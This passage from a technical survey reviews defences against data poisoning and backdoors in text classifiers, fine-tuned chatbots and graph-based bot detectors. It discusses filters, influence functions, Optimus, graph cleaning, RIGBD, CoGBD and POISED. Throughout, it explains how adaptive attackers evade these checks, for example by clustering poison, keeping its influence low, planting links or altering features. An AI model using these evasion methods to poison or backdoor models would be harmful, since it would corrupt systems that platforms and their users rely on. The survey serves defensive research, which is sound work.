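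CUBE can also miss poison when there is little of it. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested it on film reviews with 0.3% of the training data poisoned. The success rate of the paper's own attack fell only from 93.5% to 91.1%, and none of the five other attacks lost more than six percentage points. STRIP did about as badly. It checks an input to the finished model by making several altered copies and seeing whether the model's answers vary, on the assumption that a trigger will keep them the same.

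With a simpler filter, the platform trains a model on all the data, then removes the examples with the highest training loss, which are the ones the model fits worst. This assumes that poison contradicts the honest data and that the model learns the majority pattern. Honest ironic posts can also have a high loss, because their labels seem to contradict their words. Poison can have a low loss if the model has already learned what the attacker wanted.

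A nearest-neighbour filter removes examples that are far from all others. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested a version that scores each example by its distance to the fifth-nearest example. A lone poisoned post far from other examples gets a high score, but six poisoned posts close together all get low scores, because each has five near neighbours. The filter is therefore more likely to reject a single honest post about an unfamiliar subject than a coordinated campaign.

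Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how much damage an attacker who adapts to filters like these can do. They tested the loss and nearest-neighbour filters, the distance and slab filters described earlier, and one that removes examples lying outside the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter set its parameters from the whole training set, including the poisoned examples. The researchers then searched for the poisoned examples that would most damage a linear classifier while still passing the filters.

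In one study, researchers designed attacks to get past data filters and added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Older attacks that didn't account for filters had failed against the same defences. The new attacks got past the nearest-neighbour filter by placing poisoned examples close together. They got past the loss filter because the researchers first chose the bad model they wanted, then picked examples that this model would fit well.

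These results are historical, and the test was severe because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's method. The classifier was simple, and Koh and colleagues note that an example that passes the automated filters might still look odd to a human expert. The attack also did badly in Wang and colleagues' streaming tests. Koh and colleagues' main point still holds. Anomaly detectors suit unusual examples that arise independently, such as faulty records, but an attacker can arrange his examples so they make each other look normal.

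Recent studies have found the same weakness in defences for large language models. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that gave a model a favourable attitude to a chosen target even after defenders paraphrased the data or screened it with a language model given unrealistically strong help. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied text planted on ordinary websites. Its most conspicuous poison, formatted like a chat transcript, would be easy to filter, but stealthier formats also worked.

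### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training example changed one of the model's predictions, without retraining the model to find out. As before, g and v are gradients of the loss, here on the training example and on a test example. The influence is

−v · H⁻¹g

where H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. A negative value means that the training example reduced the loss on the test example, and a positive value means that it raised it. H has a row and a column for every parameter in the model, so nobody can invert it exactly for a large model, and detectors rely on approximations.

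This method is appealing because it measures how a post changes the model. A poisoned post can look entirely normal, but it is only useful to an attacker if it changes the model. Useful honest examples change the model too, so a detector needs some way to tell harmful changes from helpful ones.

Li (2026), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, does this by reversing the meaning of test sentences, for example by adding "not". An unpoisoned positive review should improve the model's predictions on positive sentences and worsen them on negative ones, so its influence should change sign when the test sentence is reversed. A poisoned example should have a strong influence that stays the same, because the model has learned to respond to the trigger rather than the sentiment. In Li's main attacks, the trigger was the name "James Bond", which replaced other people's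 names.

Li tested the detector on 1,000 film-review examples, of which 3.3% were poisoned. With one way of reversing sentences, it found all the poisoned examples, but its precision was only 3.5%, close to the 3.3% it would have had by flagging every example. With several kinds of transformation, the detector could search for examples whose influence varied unusually. It then flagged all 33 poisoned examples and 17 clean ones, a precision of 66%.

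A stricter version, which required agreement between different kinds of transformation, had 100% precision and 91% recall. But the reported accuracy of 95.0% does not fit these figures. A detector that finds 30 of 33 poisoned examples and flags no clean ones would be right 99.7% of the time, so this result needs checking.

The 66% version has a false positive rate of about 1.8%. On a platform where one post in a thousand is poisoned, its precision would be about 5%. The method also depends on reversing the meaning of a test sentence. This is easy enough for praise and criticism, but a threat or an invented news story has no obvious opposite.

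Averaging can also hide poison aimed at one target. Li's software averages each training example's influence over a set of test sentences. If an example affects only one of 1,000 sentences, however strongly, its average influence is a thousandth of its effect on that sentence. Enneifer and colleagues could choose damaging training comments because they knew which comment they wanted misclassified. A platform usually does not know the target until the comment appears.

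In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) combined influence rankings with content checks to protect summarisation models. They fine-tuned a model on the suspect data and ranked each document-summary pair in that data by its influence on 1,000 clean documents. They then checked the most influential pairs for summaries that reversed the document's sentiment, changed its facts, added insults or introduced bias against a group.

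They report a detection precision of 85% to 92%, but their attackers poisoned 5% to 20% of the data, and high precision is much easier to reach when that much is poisoned. Software can also check a summary against its source document, but few social media posts come with one.

They also tested four adaptive attacks, which used poison with only moderate influence, mixed different kinds of harm, disguised the gradients or spread the poison across training batches. After detection and unlearning, the models recovered 78% to 82% of their original behaviour, compared with 85.3% after ordinary attacks. These results are encouraging, but they measure detection and repair together. The four strategies were also chosen in advance. An attacker who searched for whatever defeated this detector, as Koh and colleagues did with theirs, might do more damage.

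The clean documents are another possible weakness. If a defender has none, Thota and Nilizadeh suggest treating training examples with low influence as probably clean. An attacker who deliberately keeps the poison's influence low could then get some of it into the set used to judge the rest.

### A recent test of anomaly detectors

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on a more realistic share of poison, mixing 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones from a maths question-and-answer dataset. They tested three anomaly detectors, each on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. CVDD learns a compact description of normal text, DATE trains itself on tasks involving words and whole sequences, and SIK converts a language model's representations into simpler features before scoring them.

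In five of these nine settings, no poisoned examples were detected. The best result came from running CVDD on the answers alone, with a precision of 36.9%, a recall of 38.8% and an F1 of 0.378. These figures are consistent with CVDD catching 38 of the 98 poisoned answers left after duplicate removal and wrongly flagging 65 honest ones. When CVDD was run on questions and answers together, its F1 fell to 0.139.

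DATE's recall of 40% on the questions is based on too few poisoned examples to show anything. Its precision was only 2%, and the researchers let each detector flag 2% of the examples. These figures imply that DATE caught about two of only five or so distinct poisoned questions.

They also asked a language model to judge each example for relevance, safety and several other qualities. It found 4.1% of the poison with a precision of 1.7%, slightly worse than choosing examples at random. The poisoned examples were sensible maths questions and answers with nothing harmful in them, so the model had little reason to flag them.

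The test gave the detectors one advantage, because they were set to flag roughly the true share of poison, which a platform would not know. Unpoisoned maths exercises are also more uniform than social media posts, which should make unusual examples stand out. However, Furukawa and Oprea tested only one kind of poison, and detectors may do better against cruder attacks.

### Making use of what a filter catches

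A platform can tolerate a weak filter if it learns from the poison the filter does catch. *Optimus* takes this approach with chatbots that might learn abuse from their fine-tuning data. To test filtering alone, its researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, an older Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on conversations of which 30% were offensive. The chatbot then gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic remarks, compared with 8.8% after clean training. Removing the examples flagged by the best of three toxicity classifiers lowered the rate only to 28.2%.

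Subtler toxicity was harder to filter. It included replies that agreed with abuse, repeated stereotypes or ignored signs that a user might self-harm. With 10% of the data poisoned in this way, the rate was 59.6% without a filter and 44.1% with the best one.

Optimus keeps the flagged conversations but replaces each toxic reply with a safe one, either a stock phrase or a reply written by another language model. After fine-tuning the chatbot on these conversations, it uses DPO to train the chatbot to prefer each safe reply to the toxic one it replaced. With the same classifier, the full method cut toxic replies to 1.2% or less for offensive language and about 3% for the subtler kind. With commercial classifiers from OpenAI and Google, which missed more, the rate ranged from 0.8% to 15.4%.

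This is probably because the pairs teach the model a general preference, which also counteracts toxic examples that the filter missed. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* describes REACT, a related defence for text classifiers. Once someone has identified the poison's style, REACT adds examples in the same style with different labels, so that the style no longer predicts the attacker's chosen label.

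The Optimus researchers say their method can tolerate a classifier that misses 85% of one kind of toxicity. Their results support this for two of the three kinds, stereotypes and ignoring a user's distress. For the most common kind, agreeing with abuse, the chatbot still gave toxic replies 46% of the time at that miss rate. The rate was about 60% with no defence, but only 13.1% after clean training.

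Optimus did well against the adaptive attackers in its own tests. One attacker rewrote toxic examples so that a language model would judge them harmless, but this lowered the classifier's recall by less than three points. A stronger attacker with full access to the classifier added an optimised string of text and lowered recall by 52 points, but the chatbot's rate of toxic replies was still only 7.9%. The most successful attack made the model that writes the safe replies produce some toxic ones, which left the rate at 17.3%.

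The researchers also repeated Weeks and colleagues' adaptive attacks on DD-BART, the small chatbot that retrains on recent conversations with users. Without a defence, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 54.8% of toxic remarks. Weeks and colleagues' filter reduced this to 18.1%, and Optimus reduced it to 0.6%. For the backdoor, the rates were 62.2% without a defence, 15.6% with the filter and 0.04% with Optimus. Few tests of text defences come closer to the conditions of a chatbot that keeps learning from a live service, although automated agents again played the hostile users.

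The Llama experiments measured toxicity with another classifier, which caught only about 60% of toxic replies in its own tests, so the true rates were probably higher both with and without Optimus. The defence also works only against harms that a toxicity classifier can at least partly recognise. Such a classifier is unlikely to flag the polite false claims about invented animals that Hillel and colleagues used.

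### What each method costs and needs

The methods differ considerably in what they require of a platform that regularly updates its models. The table also gives the most relevant evidence on how well each method works against poison designed to avoid detection.

| Method | Clean data needed | Computing for each update | Result against harder attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | A small sample to set the threshold, though it can run without one | One language-model calculation for each word in a post, plus one for the whole post | Emotional-style triggers still worked at least 98% of the time |
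| CUBE | None | A training run before filtering and another after it | Barely reduced attacks that poisoned 0.3% of the data |
| Training loss | None | A training run before filtering and another after it | Failed against Koh and colleagues' attacks |
| Nearest neighbours | None | Comparing each post with many others | Failed when the attacker placed poison close together |
| Influence functions | 1,000 documents in Thota and Nilizadeh's method | A training run, then gradients for every example | Recovery fell from 85.3% to between 78% and 82% |
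| *Optimus* | No labelled examples, but a trustworthy safety-trained model | About twice the usual fine-tuning time, plus writing the safe replies | Toxic replies stayed at or below 17.3% |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different attacks, models and amounts of poison. ONION and CUBE performed badly even though the attackers in their tests did not search for the best way around them. The tests of Thota and Nilizadeh's detector and of Optimus did include attackers who knew about the defence, but each defence's own designers ran those tests.

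Influence functions may require too much computation for very large collections. Li needed up to four hours on one A100, a high-end graphics processor, to score 1,000 examples with six transformations, using a very small language model. At that rate, scoring a million posts a day would require about 170 such processors running continuously. Thota and Nilizadeh used a faster approximation, which took less than an hour on one processor for models with 400 million parameters. A platform could also compute influence scores only for the few posts flagged by a faster filter or a user complaint.

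Optimus is more practical to run. Fine-tuning on one set of 22,000 examples took 2.49 hours on two A100 processors with Optimus and 1.22 hours without it, not counting the time to write the safe replies. That would be fast enough for a monthly update.

Several of these methods need a model that has already trained on the suspect data. With continual fine-tuning, engineers can train a trial version, use it to find poison, and discard it without releasing it. In online learning, there may be no time for a trial. Fluency scoring doesn't need one, because a separate language model can score each post as it arrives, but it is one of the easiest checks for an attacker to pass.

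## Why planted accounts and links are hard to spot, and how graph cleaning performs

A fake account's posts can look ordinary, so many bot and spam detectors also look at its connections. They use a graph in which each account is a point and each follow, reply or friendship is a link. The graph is also training data, and anyone who opens an account can add to it.

### How one link changes a classification

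A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each account, taken from features such as its profile text and how often it posts. Each layer mixes an account's numbers with those of the accounts it links to, then multiplies the result by weights learned in training. After two layers, an account's classification depends on accounts up to two links away.

A simplified version with one number per account, one layer and no learned weights shows what a new link can do. Suppose each account has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its profile looks like a bot's. The network averages the account's score with its neighbours' scores and classifies anything above 0.5 as a bot. A spam account scores 0.7 and its two neighbours score 0.6 and 0.5:

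(0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.6

The network correctly calls it a bot. The spammer then adds a link to an ordinary person who scores 0.1:

(0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.475

The account now passes as human, although its profile hasn't changed. Changing the classification of an account with more links takes more of these added links. If a spam account and its 20 neighbours average 0.6, the spammer needs six such links. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found a similar pattern in citation networks, where the number of link changes needed to get one paper misclassified was usually proportional to the number of links it already had.

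This example fools a finished model, but links can also damage training. The network combines each labelled account's numbers with those of its neighbours, then learns its weights from the results. If spammers link many of their accounts to ordinary people, the combined numbers for bots and people become harder to tell apart, and the network learns a worse rule for everyone. A link usually stays in the graph after training, so the same link can also fool the finished model. Rolling back to a checkpoint restores the old weights but doesn't remove the link.

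### Why the graph is so exposed

Following someone on most public platforms takes one click and no permission. A platform can give more weight to mutual follows, but some people follow back nearly everyone.

A poisoned post affects other users only if it changes the model, but a planted link can also affect them directly by changing the information the model uses to classify them. In a two-layer model, a fake account that links to someone with 200 neighbours contributes a little to the classification of all 200.

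Fake accounts can also enter the training graph without anyone checking whether they are real. TwiBot-20, a public Twitter dataset for bot detection, contains 229,580 accounts. Only 11,826 of them are labeled, but the rest still supply features and links.

Genuine users also create many links between dissimilar accounts. Reporters follow extremists, and people follow relatives they have nothing in common with. Even in the two citation networks that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, 20% and 26% of links joined papers on different subjects. Cleaning that removed every such link would delete a fifth to a quarter of the genuine links.

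Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RoBCtrl*, measured the effect of well-chosen links on bot detectors. Their simulated attacker controlled 150 existing bots and 50 new ones, whose features a generative model produced by slightly altering real account data. Software trained by trial and error then chose which accounts the bots should link to. The attacker knew the graph and the accounts' features but not the detector, so it trained the software against a substitute detector. The table shows the accuracy of four detectors on TwiBot-20 and on Cresci-15, a smaller and older dataset.

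| Detector | TwiBot-20, before | TwiBot-20, after | Cresci-15, before | Cresci-15, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.1% | 71.9% | 91.8% | 63.2% |
| GAT | 85.5% | 54.1% | 92.0% | 48.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 85.4% | 84.0% | 95.1% | 56.6% |
| AirGNN | 72.7% | 55.3% | 94.4% | 45.2% |

Calling every labelled account a bot would be right about 56% of the time on TwiBot-20 and 63% on Cresci-15, so several of these detectors became useless. On TwiBot-20 the attacker added about 9,100 links, a 4% increase. Each bot gained roughly 46, which would not look strange on a real account. Adding random links instead lowered GAT's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

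GraphSAGE did well on TwiBot-20, and Yang and colleagues think this is because it samples only some of each account's neighbours and so missed most of the planted links. The same sampling did not protect it on Cresci-15, where the attacker added 15% more links.

The attack did much less damage on MGTAB, a dataset in which accounts have about 178 links each. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the dense graph. That is only part of the explanation, because two of the six detectors had little accuracy to lose. They scored about 73% or less before the attack, no better than labeling every account human.

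Yang and colleagues call the altered graphs poisoned, but they describe using them against detectors that were already trained. The results are therefore better evidence of how to fool a detector than of how to corrupt what it learns. The table's results also come from a single random seed. Over five runs, GCN's accuracy on the attacked Cresci-15 graph averaged 65%, with a spread of almost nine points.

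### What "unnoticeable" means for a graph

Researchers who study graph attacks usually require the changes to be unnoticeable, and they measure this in several ways. These measures would do little to stop a fake account with a plausible profile and 40 links.

The most common measure is a limit on the number of changed links, and it is the only one Mujkanovic and colleagues used. Researchers often set the limit as a share of all links, such as 5%. On a network with a billion links, that would allow 50 million changes, and nobody would notice a new fake account with 40 links. Other researchers set the limit as a share of the target account's own links. This makes sense for an established account, but a new fake account's links are all new, and there is no clean version to compare them with.

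Some researchers also require the attack to preserve degree statistics, meaning how many accounts have one link, two links and so on. In these statistics, the gardening account looks like any other account with 40 links. If a spammer opened 1,000 such accounts on a network of a million, the share of accounts with 40 links would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. In five runs on TwiBot-20, Yang and colleagues' attack raised the average number of links per account from 1.97 to 2.01, while GCN's accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. Mujkanovic and colleagues left out the degree requirement partly because earlier work had found that enforcing it hardly weakened attacks.

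Other statistics can reveal more. On Cresci-15, the largest connected group grew from 1,275 accounts to 1,778, which an engineer would almost certainly notice. On TwiBot-20, where most accounts were already connected, it grew by just 0.1%, and a large platform would look more like TwiBot-20.

Similarity between neighbours is a third measure, and it suits text well because people tend to link to others with similar interests. The fake gardener can score well on it by copying a few phrases from real gardeners.

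All these measures assume that the correct classification stays the same if the change is small enough. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) challenges this assumption. Suppose 80% of links join accounts of the same kind, and an account's own features give no clue. Each link to a human then multiplies the odds that the account is human by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three such links give odds of 64 to 1. If the account adds four links to bots, the odds become

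4³ / 4⁴ = 1/4

and "bot" is now the better guess. A classifier that still answers "human" is ignoring evidence. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* calls this over-robustness and uses a reference classifier to decide when the correct answer has changed.

A new link gives a bot detector evidence about who runs an account, but it doesn't change who runs it. Sometimes the operator does change, as when a criminal steals an account and connects it to a spam network. The detector should then change its answer, so a test that counts every changed answer as a failure would reward a detector that missed the theft.

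### Cutting links between unlike accounts

The simplest way to clean a graph is to remove links between accounts that have little in common. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) introduced a version that needs only one pass through the links. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of features two accounts share divided by the number that at least one of them has.

Suppose two accounts each use 12 words from a fixed list and share 6 of them. Together they use 18 different words, so their similarity is 6/18, or 0.33. Two other accounts also use 12 words each but share only 1, so their similarity is 1/23, or 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, the platform keeps the link between the first two accounts and cuts the one between the other two.

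A spammer can defeat this rule by copying one more word. Sharing two words out of 12 gives a similarity of 2/22, or 0.09, so the link stays. The spammer doesn't need to know the threshold, because copying six words would pass almost any threshold that a platform could use without cutting most honest links.

The rule can also cut honest links. A grandmother who writes in Portuguese and her grandson who writes in English may share no words. Similarly, if a quiet user's 12 words all appear among the 300 that a busy journalist uses, their similarity is still only 12/300, or 0.04, and the platform cuts the link. People who write little or use a minority language would lose the most links, so the network would have less information about them and be more likely to misclassify them.

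*Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) gives two observations behind this kind of pruning: attackers usually add links rather than remove them, and they prefer to link dissimilar accounts. Both observations describe attacks designed without the defence in mind. Pruning also needs features to compare, as *DefenseVGAE* (2020) points out, so it cannot help with accounts that have empty profiles.

### Cleaning by broad patterns

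Low-rank cleaning ignores the text and uses only the overall pattern of links. The software writes the graph as a table with a row and a column for every account, puts a 1 wherever two accounts are linked, and rebuilds the table from a small number of its strongest patterns. A typical pattern is a group whose members all link to each other. Isolated links that fit no strong pattern get much smaller values in the rebuilt table. Researchers developed the idea after observing that Nettack, an early graph attack, mainly disturbed the weaker patterns.

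For example, take ten accounts that all link to each other, and count each as linked to itself. A fake account links to one of them. If the software keeps only the strongest pattern in the links, the weight of the fake account's link drops from 1 to about 0.10. But if the fake account links to all ten, it becomes part of the pattern, and each of its links keeps a weight of about 0.92. An honest newcomer who links to one member of the group also has that link reduced to about 0.10, so the cleaning can weaken a real user's link while leaving a spammer's links almost intact. *DefenseVGAE* also reports that low-rank cleaning does not always perform well on clean data.

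Pro-GNN alternates between learning a corrected graph and training the classifier. It can change the weight of any link if this improves classification. Penalties keep the new graph close to the original and favour few links, a small number of strong patterns and similar neighbours. This is more flexible than a fixed threshold but takes much more computing. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe Pro-GNN as very computationally demanding to train, even on small graphs.

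GNNGuard compares accounts inside the neural network. At each layer, it measures the cosine similarity between the vectors representing two neighbours, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. It drops links that score below 0.1 and gives more similar neighbours more influence. Because each layer mixes in information from neighbours, two people who share few words but many friends can look similar in later layers, and so can a target and a fake account that has spent a month following the same people.

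### What happened when attackers adapted

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 graph defences and re-tested seven popular ones, including link pruning, low-rank cleaning, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard. They chose the seven before running any experiments and tuned most of them to be as robust as possible. They then designed attacks for each defence, some that change the graph before training and others that change it afterwards.

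One study scored each defence on its accuracy over a range of attack sizes. Scores were on average 40% lower under attacks that took the defence into account than under standard attacks, which ignore it. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary graph neural network with no defence. Low-rank cleaning failed completely on one citation network, where changing 2% of the links brought accuracy below 24%.

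A first proof of concept for breaking link pruning took about half an hour of work, and breaking low-rank cleaning took three days. The attack on low-rank cleaning worked best when it added links to papers that already had many, since such links fit the strong patterns that the cleaning keeps. Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard and two other defences, although attackers have usually been observed to add links.

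Two defences kept some advantage in some settings, although less than originally reported. GRAND trains on many randomly altered copies of the data, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with something close to a median. In the earlier example, the median of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.55, so the spam account would still count as a bot after adding one link and would need a second to avoid detection.

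The attacker in these tests was much stronger than a social media user. He knew the model, its parameters and all the data, and could add or delete links between strangers, whereas a user can change only his own. The main tests used citation networks of about 2,500 and 2,100 papers, because most of the defences could not handle much larger ones. We therefore can't use the results to predict how many links a spammer would need on a real platform. They show that a defence's success against attacks that weren't designed to beat it is poor evidence of its strength. An attacker doesn't always need full knowledge, because attacks designed for Pro-GNN also worked well against several other defences.

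### Backdoors in a graph

In a graph backdoor, the trigger can be a small cluster of accounts whose features the attacker chooses. The attacker attaches such clusters to some training accounts that have the label he wants, such as "human". After training, he attaches a similar cluster to a spam account, and the detector classifies the spam account as human. In the tests below, the attacker could also set the labels of the accounts he poisoned. A real attacker could do this only on a platform that takes labels from user reports or a similar source.

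*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes RIGBD, a defence that looks for accounts whose classification depends too heavily on a few links. It first trains a model on the poisoned graph. It then removes each link with a probability of 50%, classifies every labelled account again, and repeats this 20 times. An ordinary account's neighbours mostly support the same classification, so losing half of them changes little, but a poisoned account's classification changes sharply whenever it loses its link to the trigger.

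If one link connects the trigger, the chance that at least one of five rounds removes it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If two links connect it, both must disappear in the same round, and the chance of that happening within five rounds is only 76%. With 20 rounds, it is above 99%. Removing links one at a time would fail when there are two, because the other link would keep the trigger attached.

On OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, the researchers poisoned 565 papers with each of three attacks. RIGBD found 85% to 96% of the poisoned papers, with a precision of 90% to 96%, and the backdoors then almost never worked.

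RIGBD trains a new model to be less confident in the attacker's label for the suspicious accounts it finds, rather than simply deleting them. This also weakens similar triggers that it missed. In one test with weak settings, it found only 17.4% of the poisoned papers. Deleting those and training normally left the backdoor working about 80% of the time, but RIGBD's training cut this to 1.86%. *Optimus* similarly benefited from the poison it caught by training chatbots on safe replies.

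Later attackers used a different method. The table shows how often four backdoors worked on OGB-arxiv in tests from *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Outlier removal drops accounts that a model of normal accounts reconstructs poorly. CoGBD is the paper's own defence.

| Attack | How the trigger is disguised | No defence | Link pruning | Outlier removal | RIGBD | CoGBD |
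|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Hardly at all | 92.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UGBA | Resembles the paper it attaches to | 99.1% | 92.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.9% |
| DPGBA | Resembles normal papers | 96.8% | 0.2% | 96.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
| SPEAR | Changes a paper's own features and adds no links | 96.6% | 98.9% | 72.6% | 96.6% | 0% |

Each attack got past a defence that had stopped an earlier one. RIGBD fails against SPEAR because it searches for suspicious links and SPEAR adds none. Across four datasets, SPEAR still worked 62% to almost 100% of the time against RIGBD. A social media user could carry out something like SPEAR by editing their profile.

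These figures also depend heavily on the details of the test. Pan, Chen and colleagues found that link pruning reduced DPGBA's success rate to 0.2% on this dataset, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the attack still worked 90% of the time. Since results for the same defence and attack can differ this much, we can't tell from a single table which defence is best.

CoGBD compares each account with its neighbours and with what a separate model predicts from both. Pan, Chen and colleagues found that poisoned accounts resemble their neighbours less on average, whether the attacker uses links or features. For SPEAR on OGB-arxiv, average similarity was 0.09 for poisoned papers and 0.81 for clean ones. On a dataset from the photo site Flickr, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.32, but CoGBD still stopped the attack.

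By default, CoGBD treats the strangest 3% of accounts as suspicious. On OGB-arxiv this would be about 4,100 papers in the training graph, so although CoGBD found all 565 that SPEAR poisoned, its precision was at most 14%. On a network where one account in 1,000 is poisoned, its precision could not exceed 3.3%. CoGBD can tolerate so many mistakes because it reduces the influence of most suspicious accounts gradually, and its accuracy on clean papers stayed about the same. None of the four attacks was designed to defeat CoGBD, and an attacker who knew about it would try to make his accounts resemble their neighbours.

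According to *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), earlier defences often remove many clean accounts or leave part of the backdoor in place. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) tests a single defence against backdoors, changed links and added accounts. This is closer to a platform's situation, since engineers don't know which attack to expect.

Even perfect cleaning of the training graph may not stop an attack. Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed every DPGBA trigger from the training data and trained a new model. On Cora, a small citation network, the trigger still produced the attacker's chosen label 35% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. The trigger resembles the usual neighbours of the chosen class, so it can lead even a model trained on clean data to predict that class. Similarly, a bot detector trained on clean data may classify a bot as human if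 it is surrounded by convincing human profiles.

### Certificates for graphs

Randomized smoothing is one way to provide certificates for graphs. It classifies many copies of the graph, each with different links removed at random, and takes a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small number of added links cannot reverse it. But the guarantee covers only a limited number of added links, and a group that controls hundreds of fake accounts can add more than that.

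Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tried smoothing against backdoors. On OGB-arxiv, the backdoors still worked 40% to 43% of the time, and accuracy on clean papers fell by 5 to 7 points. This result is empirical and doesn't contradict any certificate, but it suggests that smoothing is an incomplete defence against a strong trigger, even with that loss of accuracy.

### Watching how messages spread

A platform can examine where a message appears instead of who links to whom. *POISED* (Nilizadeh, Labrèche and colleagues, 2017) is based on the idea that ordinary messages spread through communities interested in their subject, while spam appears wherever the spammer has accounts. A football joke will usually appear among football fans, but an advertisement posted from stolen accounts may appear among football fans, nurses and amateur astronomers on the same day.

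The POISED system divides part of Twitter into communities of closely connected users and identifies the subjects each community discusses. It groups near-identical messages and records how likely each group is to appear in communities interested in each subject. A classifier then learns to tell spam from ordinary messages by these patterns. It also considers how many users posted a message relative to how often the message appeared.

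Nilizadeh and colleagues report that POISED identified spam with 91% precision and 93% recall on about 1.3 million tweets. The 1.3 million seems to be the size of their full labelled collection, because their counts for the tested part add up to about 1.02 million. The 91% and 93% figures also include automatic messages from apps as spam. When only deliberate spam was counted, precision was 85% to 87% and recall was 95%.

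The researchers balanced the data so that about half of the message groups were spam. At that ratio, 91% precision and 93% recall imply a false positive rate of about 9%. If one message group in 1,000 were malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1%. POISED could still help staff decide what to read first, but a platform could not use it alone to remove posts.

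POISED also worked fairly well with data from only 20% of the communities that a message would eventually reach, with 88% precision and 75% recall. Early detection matters more for a system that learns from each message as it arrives than for one trained monthly, where the platform can wait.

Nilizadeh and colleagues then simulated attackers who copied the spread of harmless messages in the communities they had infiltrated. With 30% of communities infiltrated, precision fell to 82% and recall to 87% if the attacker poisoned the data before training, and to 75% and 52% if the attack came only after training. With every community infiltrated, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 90% to 65% with poisoning and to 15% with the attack after training.

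Poisoning looks like the weaker attack here partly because of the experimental setup. People had labelled the training messages, so the imitation spam still carried the correct label, and the classifier could learn to recognise it. A platform that takes its labels from user reports would not have this advantage.

The method also needs many similar messages. POISED grouped messages by shared sequences of words, but a spammer can now have a language model reword each one. Poisoned posts with different wording, such as the varied conversations in Weeks and colleagues' experiments, might never form a group large enough to analyse.

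### Using text and links together

Combining detectors helps most when an attacker can evade only one of them. The platform in the earlier example had 1,000 poisoned posts in a million and a text detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Suppose it also had a graph detector that performed equally well and whose mistakes were unrelated to the text detector's.

If the platform rejects only posts that both detectors flag, it catches about 900 poisoned posts and rejects about 100 honest ones, for a precision of 90%. But if an attacker rewrites the poisoned posts so that the text detector's recall falls to 10%, the platform catches only about 95 of them, because a post needs to pass only one detector to be accepted.

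If the platform rejects anything that either detector flags, it still catches about 955 of the rewritten posts, but it also rejects nearly 20,000 honest posts a day. If the attacker has also disguised his links, so that both detectors have 10% recall, the platform catches only 190 of the rewritten posts.

The assumption that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes is also optimistic. An honest user who writes in a minority language may have unusual text and few similar neighbours, so both detectors may flag them.

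Real attackers can control both features and links. RoBCtrl altered the bots' features as well as their links, and SPEAR got past a link-based defence through features alone. Combining the two detectors therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, especially if both rely on material that the attacker wrote.

Evidence that depends on other people's actions would be more useful to engineers because it is harder to fake. A spammer can follow 500 strangers in a day more easily than he can get 500 honest strangers to follow him, reply to him or repost his messages. POISED kept much of its accuracy with 30% of communities infiltrated because the attacker had no control over the other 70%. But giving such evidence more weight would disadvantage honest newcomers, who have no followers yet, and would encourage spammers to buy or steal accounts that real people already trust.

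## Judging users by their record instead of post by post

Shuster and colleagues found that people who had sent BlenderBot 3 one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another. A platform can therefore learn something about a doubtful post or report from the account's other posts and reports.

Suppose a platform compares users' labels with a classifier's predictions. The classifier disagrees with 20% of an honest user's labels, because it makes mistakes, and with 60% of a hostile user's. If the platform rejects every label the classifier disagrees with, it catches 60% of the hostile users' labels and wrongly rejects 20% of the honest ones. If it waits until each user has given ten labels and rejects everyone with at least five disagreements, it catches 83% of hostile users and wrongly rejects only 3% of honest ones. If it waits for thirty labels and rejects everyone with at least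 twelve disagreements, it catches 99% and wrongly rejects 1%.

This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes about a user are independent. They often aren't, because a classifier that handles a dialect badly will make repeated mistakes about the users who write in it.

### The SafetyMix tests

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared filters that judge single examples with filters that also consider the user. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, takes sentences that crowdworkers wrote for an earlier study of chatbot safety and assigns about ten to each simulated user. In each test, a classifier learned from 200 utterances, with half the users acting as trolls, and then labeled 1,000 new ones as safe or unsafe. The error rates below give safe and unsafe text equal weight, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

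Helpers always label correctly. Ordinary trolls reverse 80% of their labels, and each other kind of troll follows its own fixed pattern.

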